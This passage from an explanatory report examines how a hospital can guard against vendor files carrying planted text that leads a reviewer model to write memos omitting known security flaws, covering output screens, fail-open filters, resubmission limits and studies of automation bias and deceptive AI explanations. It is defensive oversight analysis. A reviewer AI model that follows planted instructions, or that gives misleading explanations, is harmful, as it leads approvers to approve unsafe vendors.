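None of this protects the approver if the memo on their screen differs from the one the software checked. One way to ensure the two are identical is to store a *hash*, a short code calculated from the memo's exact text, with the screening result. The approval page then displays a memo only if its hash matches the stored one. Any cleaning or formatting should happen before screening, or the hashes will differ.

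Streaming breaks this rule because it shows text while the model is still writing. Microsoft's *Content filtering* documentation for Azure OpenAI describes an optional mode that shows text at once and filters it afterwards. As of October 2024, the warning could arrive up to about 1,000 characters late. The default mode checks each chunk before releasing it, and in April 2026 Microsoft still described streamed text as reaching the user in segments.

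A coverage check has to wait for the whole memo, because flaws missing from the earlier text might appear in the last paragraph. The hospital should therefore not show the approver an unfinished memo. Checking text in chunks is reasonable for hate speech or violence, which a filter can often recognise in a single passage.

The memo needs a new check after any edit, even one by a well-meaning colleague. Someone who shortens it to one page could cut the line about the flaws, which is the omission the vendor wanted. Automatic translations and the one-line summary in a notification email also need a check. If the vendor sends a revised file, the old result no longer applies.

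A screen that fails or times out must not count as a pass. According to Microsoft's 2024 documentation, a request still completed when the filter was down or too slow, and it returned the same status code as a normal success. Developers had to check the filter results for an error message to find out that the filter had not run. This is a defensible choice for a general chatbot service, where a broken filter would otherwise stop every conversation. At an approval gate, it would allow memos to be approved without screening during an outage.

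The hospital therefore needs three possible results: passed, flagged and not checked. An unchecked memo, or one whose file the screen read only in part, can wait for the screen to recover or go to a person who reads the file. The vendor decides how long its file is, so the hospital can't assume that every timeout is an accident.

The hospital should also keep the source document, every draft and every flag, along with the versions of the models and screens involved. If somebody overrides a flag, the record should include their name and reason. In its guidance, the FDA asks for similar records even when the laboratory clearly made a mistake, and notes that frequent laboratory errors suggest a deeper problem, such as poor training or badly maintained equipment. Likewise, if hospital staff keep dismissing flags for the same reason, somebody should fix the screen.

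These records contain the planted text too. If the hospital later uses a language model to summarise its audit log, that model needs the same protection as the reviewer model.

### What to tell the vendor

Most flags are false alarms, so a hospital that accuses every flagged vendor of manipulation will mostly accuse honest ones. Even when the flag is right about the memo, the vendor may have believed that the old findings were out of scope. But if the hospital says nothing, an honest vendor can lose a contract over a misunderstanding that one email would have cleared up.

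Telling the vendor too much is also risky. When Microsoft's filter blocks a request, the error message lists each category of harmful content, its severity level, and whether it triggered the block. The message also includes a suggestion to change the text and try again. This helps a developer who triggered the filter by accident, but an attacker can use the severity levels to improve the next attempt.

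The hospital can avoid much of this conflict by asking about the facts without mentioning the screen. It could write: "Page 31 lists two critical flaws. Have you fixed them, and can you send evidence? Our review covers all open flaws, whatever their date." An honest vendor can answer that easily, and a dishonest one learns very little from it, because anyone who had read page 31 could have asked the same thing.

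The hospital needs to disclose more when it accuses a vendor. Before the hospital rejects a vendor for manipulation or reports the vendor to anyone, a person should read the passage, and the vendor should see it and have a chance to reply. The hospital can still withhold the score, the threshold and the name of the check. If the passage was hidden, the vendor will learn that hiding it there didn't work. That seems acceptable, because otherwise the hospital would be punishing the vendor on evidence it can't contest. The two Brazilian lawyers could dispute the finding of bad faith only because the court had told them what it found.

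Resubmission also needs a limit, because a vendor can keep revising its file until it passes. A screen that independently catches half of all attempts would stop only one in eight vendors that try three times. The earlier flag should stay attached to each new version until a person resolves it.

An employer with thousands of applicants can't write to everyone whose résumé is flagged, but it can have somebody read each flagged résumé before rejecting it and keep unverified accusations out of the applicant's record.

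## What the approver still catches, and how the screen changes it

In the example of 10,000 vendor files, the reviewer model writes 9,940 memos and the output screen flags 208 of them. The other 9,732 go straight to an approver, and 30 of those are manipulated. Only the approver can stop these 30, but an approver who knows that the screen has passed a memo may read it less closely.

### Deciding from the file or ratifying the memo

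An approver who reads only the memo can notice roughly what a memo-only check can. Approvers may also have background knowledge, such as that the vendor had a data breach last year or that similar files always list a few open flaws. An approver without such knowledge can't tell the hospital's memo from an honest one about a sound product.

That approver is ratifying the memo. A decision is a ratification if the approver would make the same one whatever page 31 contained, as long as the memo stayed the same. An approver who looks up the file's own list of flaws is making a decision informed by the source, even without reading the other 39 pages. Following the memo's citations is a much weaker check, because they lead to the pages on encryption.

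Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists four conditions for oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. A hospital approver with ten minutes per memo can challenge the output and intervene, but doesn't have enough time to assess it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that AI products come with instructions to review and double-check the output but give people almost no means of doing so.

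Suppose that, without an output screen, approvers catch 40% of the manipulated memos that reach them. They might open half the files and find the problem in 70% of those, then catch 10% of the remaining memos from the text alone:

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40

If the approver opened only one file in twelve, they would catch 15%. Most of their value in this example comes from opening files, so anything that discourages them from doing so would substantially reduce that value.

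### Automation bias and approval fatigue

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, says researchers first described the bias in aviation. The review calls it plausible that fluent, confident text makes the bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

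*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from approving one request after another. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes the AI company Anthropic's description, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". An approver with automation bias believes the memo over page 31, while a tired approver may approve it without particularly trusting it. Giving each approver fewer memos should help with fatigue, but it won't help someone who trusts the memo too much.

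A high approval rate doesn't prove that either problem exists. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic reported that users of its coding tool approved 93% of permission requests. If 93% of the requests were harmless, attentive users would have approved about the same share. Measuring attention requires some requests that people should refuse.

### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic later ran such a test on Claude Code, a coding tool whose AI agent can ask for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes 1,053 paid testers who worked in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

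Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but Anthropic doesn't report randomizing the timing of the commands, and testers who clicked through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start.

Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5%) and 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). They were approving commands by hand, so reliance on the classifier can't explain the difference. The commands it missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. An approver may similarly do worse on memos that have passed a screen than on memos in general, even without knowing that the screen exists.

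Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier, so it had a commercial interest in people doing badly. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. More importantly, reviewing commands differs from reviewing memos. A programmer may see a hundred permission requests in a day and give each a second or two, while an approver might see five memos.

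Anthropic's usage data suggest that this matters. Users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Memos, like plans, are longer and rarer than permission requests. But a programmer who reads a plan knows what the program should do, while the approver doesn't know what is on page 31. The 13.6% is good evidence that a required click can involve very little review, but it isn't an estimate of the catch rate for memos.

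People also bypass an approval step that interrupts them too often. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The hospital's equivalent would be a standing approval for familiar vendors. A vendor could earn that approval by sending three honest files, then send a dishonest one.

### Bad advice with the evidence in view

Opening the file may not be enough if the approver has already read the memo. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

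| Radiologists | Correct readings with a correct suggestion | Correct readings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every radiologist had the source, the mammogram, on screen. The table somewhat overstates the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the first column above the radiologists' unaided level. Even so, the very experienced group got more than half of the readings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

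A memo also gives reasons, and reasons can make false advice more convincing. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI verdict, with or without an explanation, and could change their rating. For false headlines, a wrong verdict alone raised belief by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

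Participants who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not clearly better protected from deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines more after a deceptive explanation. This is a concern for a hospital that relies on its approver's expertise, although people who feel knowledgeable may not be experts.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. That comparison is less informative than it sounds, because honest explanations often confirm what people already think and so give them little reason to change their ratings. The explanations came from GPT-3, which is long out of date, and a current model would probably write more persuasive ones.

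Explanations raised people's belief in false headlines less when they didn't logically support the verdict. Training approvers to spot bad reasoning might therefore help with a memo that praises the vendor's encryption and concludes that the vendor's staff are well trained. It wouldn't help with the hospital's memo, because the recommendation there does follow from the memo's count of zero flaws.

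### Forming a view before seeing the advice

The obvious remedy is to make people commit to their own answer first. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 30 practising doctors and 18 final-year medical students, who classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. Half the participants saw the system's recommendation before answering. The others gave their own answer, then saw the recommendation and could revise.

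The researchers told all participants that the system was 96% accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, then zero. Participants' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last.

In the last block, people who answered before seeing the recommendation were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. With 24 people in each group, a gap of that size could be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is harmful, but it doesn't support the idea that it helps either. Among the people who answered first, initial answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, but they abandoned some correct answers after seeing a wrong recommendation. Their confidence in their own judgement had fallen faster than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96%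 led people to doubt themselves rather than the system.

Participants in Danry and colleagues' headline experiment also rated each item before seeing the AI's verdict, but the deceptive explanations still influenced them. No group skipped the first rating, so it may have reduced the effect without removing it.

At the hospital, forming a full view first would mean reading the file, which defeats the purpose of the memo. A quicker version would have the approver look up one thing in the file, such as the number of open critical flaws, before the memo appears. Nobody has tested this on memos, but it has an advantage over the heart-sound experiment because a count is less open to doubt than a heart murmur, which is a matter of judgement. A doctor can come to doubt having heard a murmur, but an approver who has just counted two flaws on page 31 knows that a memo reporting zero conflicts with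 the file.

Asking approvers whether they feel attentive won't identify the problem. Only 12.5% of the heart-sound participants reported noticing the system's decline, and only 37.5% did when asked directly about changes. Likewise, the AI review may have changed the evaluations of more than the 13.8% of AAAI respondents who said it had.

### Checking after a reliable checker

The experiments above concern trust in a recommendation. With an output screen, the approver also knows that another checker has already gone through the material. No study of this effect on review memos is available, but two laboratory experiments on visual inspection come fairly close.

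In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others received images with defects marked in red, supposedly by a robot that had inspected them first. The robot caught every defect in the first three-quarters of the experiment, then missed five. Students who followed the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the robot could make people worse but not better.

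Both groups spent about the same time on each image, uncovered about the same area, and reported working hard. Cymek and colleagues think the students with the robot kept looking but processed what they saw less carefully. If so, the hospital can't detect a loss of vigilance by logging how long approvers keep a file open.

The second experiment gives a more reassuring result. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), 57 people searched images for a particular letter, alone or as the first or second inspector in a pair. Second inspectors saw accurate marks, presented as their partner's, until the last part of the experiment, which had nine targets and no marks. There they found 3.05 targets on average, compared with 3.21 for people working alone, a difference that could easily be chance, and the two members of a pair together found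 6.06.

Workload may explain why the results differ across this research. Cymek describes an earlier study in which people who juggled several tasks put much less effort into checking after a reliable partner. She also cites a study of document checking, the closest of these tasks to reading a memo. Second readers in that study spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first reader was less reliable. An approver who handles memos between meetings is probably more at risk of checking too little than one who does nothing else.

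Removing the "screened" label might not solve the problem. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines makes the ones without warnings seem more accurate. Approvers who sometimes see flagged memos may likewise judge unflagged memos to be more accurate. The hospital could avoid this by sending flagged memos to different people, but the approvers would then lose practice in recognizing manipulation.

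### When a screen does more harm than good

Without the output screen, 40 manipulated memos reach the approvers, who catch 40% and approve 24. With it, 30 arrive. If a "screened" label lowers the catch rate to 15%, the approvers let through 25.5 on average, slightly more than before. The screen breaks even when

30 × (1 − catch rate) = 24

which gives a catch rate of 20%. This assumes that somebody handles the ten flagged memos correctly. In general, if approvers catch a share h of manipulated memos without the screen, and the screen has a marginal catch rate of c, then

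break-even catch rate = 1 − (1 − h) / (1 − c)

The table shows how far the approvers' catch rate could fall before the screen did net harm.

| Approvers' catch rate without the screen | Screen catches 10% | Screen catches 25% | Screen catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | Cannot do net harm | Cannot do net harm |
| 40% | 33% | 20% | Cannot do net harm |
| 60% | 56% | 47% | 20% |

If the screen catches at least as large a share of manipulated memos as the approvers did before, it can't increase the number that get through, even if the approvers stop paying attention altogether. The danger is greatest when good approvers check less carefully because they trust a weak screen. There is less danger at a hospital whose approvers already click through everything, because their attention can't fall much further.

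The catch rate can also fall even if the approvers stay just as attentive, because the screen removes the easier cases. In the extreme case, the approvers would have caught all ten of the memos that the screen now stops, so they would catch only 6 of the remaining 30, or 20%. The screen would then make no difference to the total caught. The rate can fall below 20% only if the approvers become less careful.

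Neither inspection experiment found a drop that large. Applying their proportional losses to the hospitals' 40% gives these results.

| Assumed effect of the screen on approvers | Catch rate | Manipulated memos approved |
|---|---|---|
| No output screen | 40% | 24 |
| Screen, no loss of attention | 40% | 18 |
| Same loss as in the letter search (Cymek) | 38% | 18.6 |
| Same loss as with the robot (Cymek and colleagues) | 31% | 20.6 |
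| Invented "screened" label | 15% | 25.5 |

On this evidence, the screen would still be worth having, and the invented fall to 15% looks pessimistic. But both experiments took place in a laboratory, where participants had to look at the images and knew that researchers would examine their work. An approver can skip the file, so a label could reduce the approver's catch rate more than it reduced the students'.

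The label may do more harm by making approvers miss honest errors. Suppose again that 5% of the 9,900 unmanipulated memos, or 495, contain a serious error. Approvers who catch 40% of them approve 297. Now suppose the screen checks only for manipulation, but approvers take "screened" to mean that everything has been checked. If their catch rate falls to 15% as a result, they approve about 420. That is over 120 extra bad memos, compared with 1.5 extra manipulated ones.

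### How a screen can direct attention instead

However, a screen can tell approvers where to look. Instead of "screened", the hospital's memo could carry the note, "We compared the memo's flaw count with the file. We did not check whether the vendor's fix dates are true." The approver would then know that the dates are still unchecked. If the note raised the catch rate from 40% to 50%, approvers would let through 15 of the 30 manipulated memos.

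For this to work, checking has to be easy. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to make that effort. A link to the vendor's own list of fixes meets the first condition. The hospital has to supply the reason, for instance by requiring the approver to enter the page where a fix date appears.

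Manipulated memos are harder for the approver to catch because they are rare, however good the label is. Cymek describes how people who seldom see a target often miss it when it appears. The output screen makes manipulation rarer still, from about one memo in 249 to one in 324. Airports counter this problem by inserting fake threat images among the scans of real bags. The hospital could add memos with known omissions to the queue and withdraw them before anyone buys anything. This would keep approvers in practice and measure their catch rate.

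A randomised trial could show whether reassurance or direction has the larger effect. All approvers would receive the same mix of sound and manipulated memos that had passed the output screen, and they could open the source files. One group would see no label, another would see "screened", and a third would see the note on what remains unchecked. The hospital would record how many manipulated memos each group approved, how many sound memos each group refused, and how often each group opened the source files. Refusals of sound memos matter because an approver who distrusts everything will also have a high catch rate.

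Comparing the groups on identical memos would separate the effect of the label from the effect of having only hard cases left. About 80 manipulated memos per group would usually be enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 40% to 20%. But only one memo in 324 is naturally manipulated, so each group would need to read about 26,000 memos to see that many. The hospital would have to plant extra manipulated memos, which might make everybody more alert than usual.

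The trial should also run for months. Spatola reports that people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and that this reliance later made them worse at spotting even obvious errors. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI weakens the skills needed for oversight. An approver who has read vendor files for ten years may do well in the first week with a screen and much worse after two years of opening almost no files.

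### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias. Article 26(2) requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of prostate-cancer software, adds that oversight must be proportionate to the risk and the context.

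These duties improve on having a person click "approve", but they set no minimum catch rate. An employer could teach its recruiters about automation bias and give them an override button, and they could still approve nearly every memo. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends "explainability dashboards" and structured procedures for overriding the system. The results from Danry and colleagues are a reason to be careful with the dashboards, because explaining a manipulated finding may make it more convincing.

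The Act's high-risk list includes systems that filter job applications. A hospital's review of a vendor's security file probably falls outside it, so the hospital would be following Article 14 by choice. The high-risk duties don't apply yet in either case. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.
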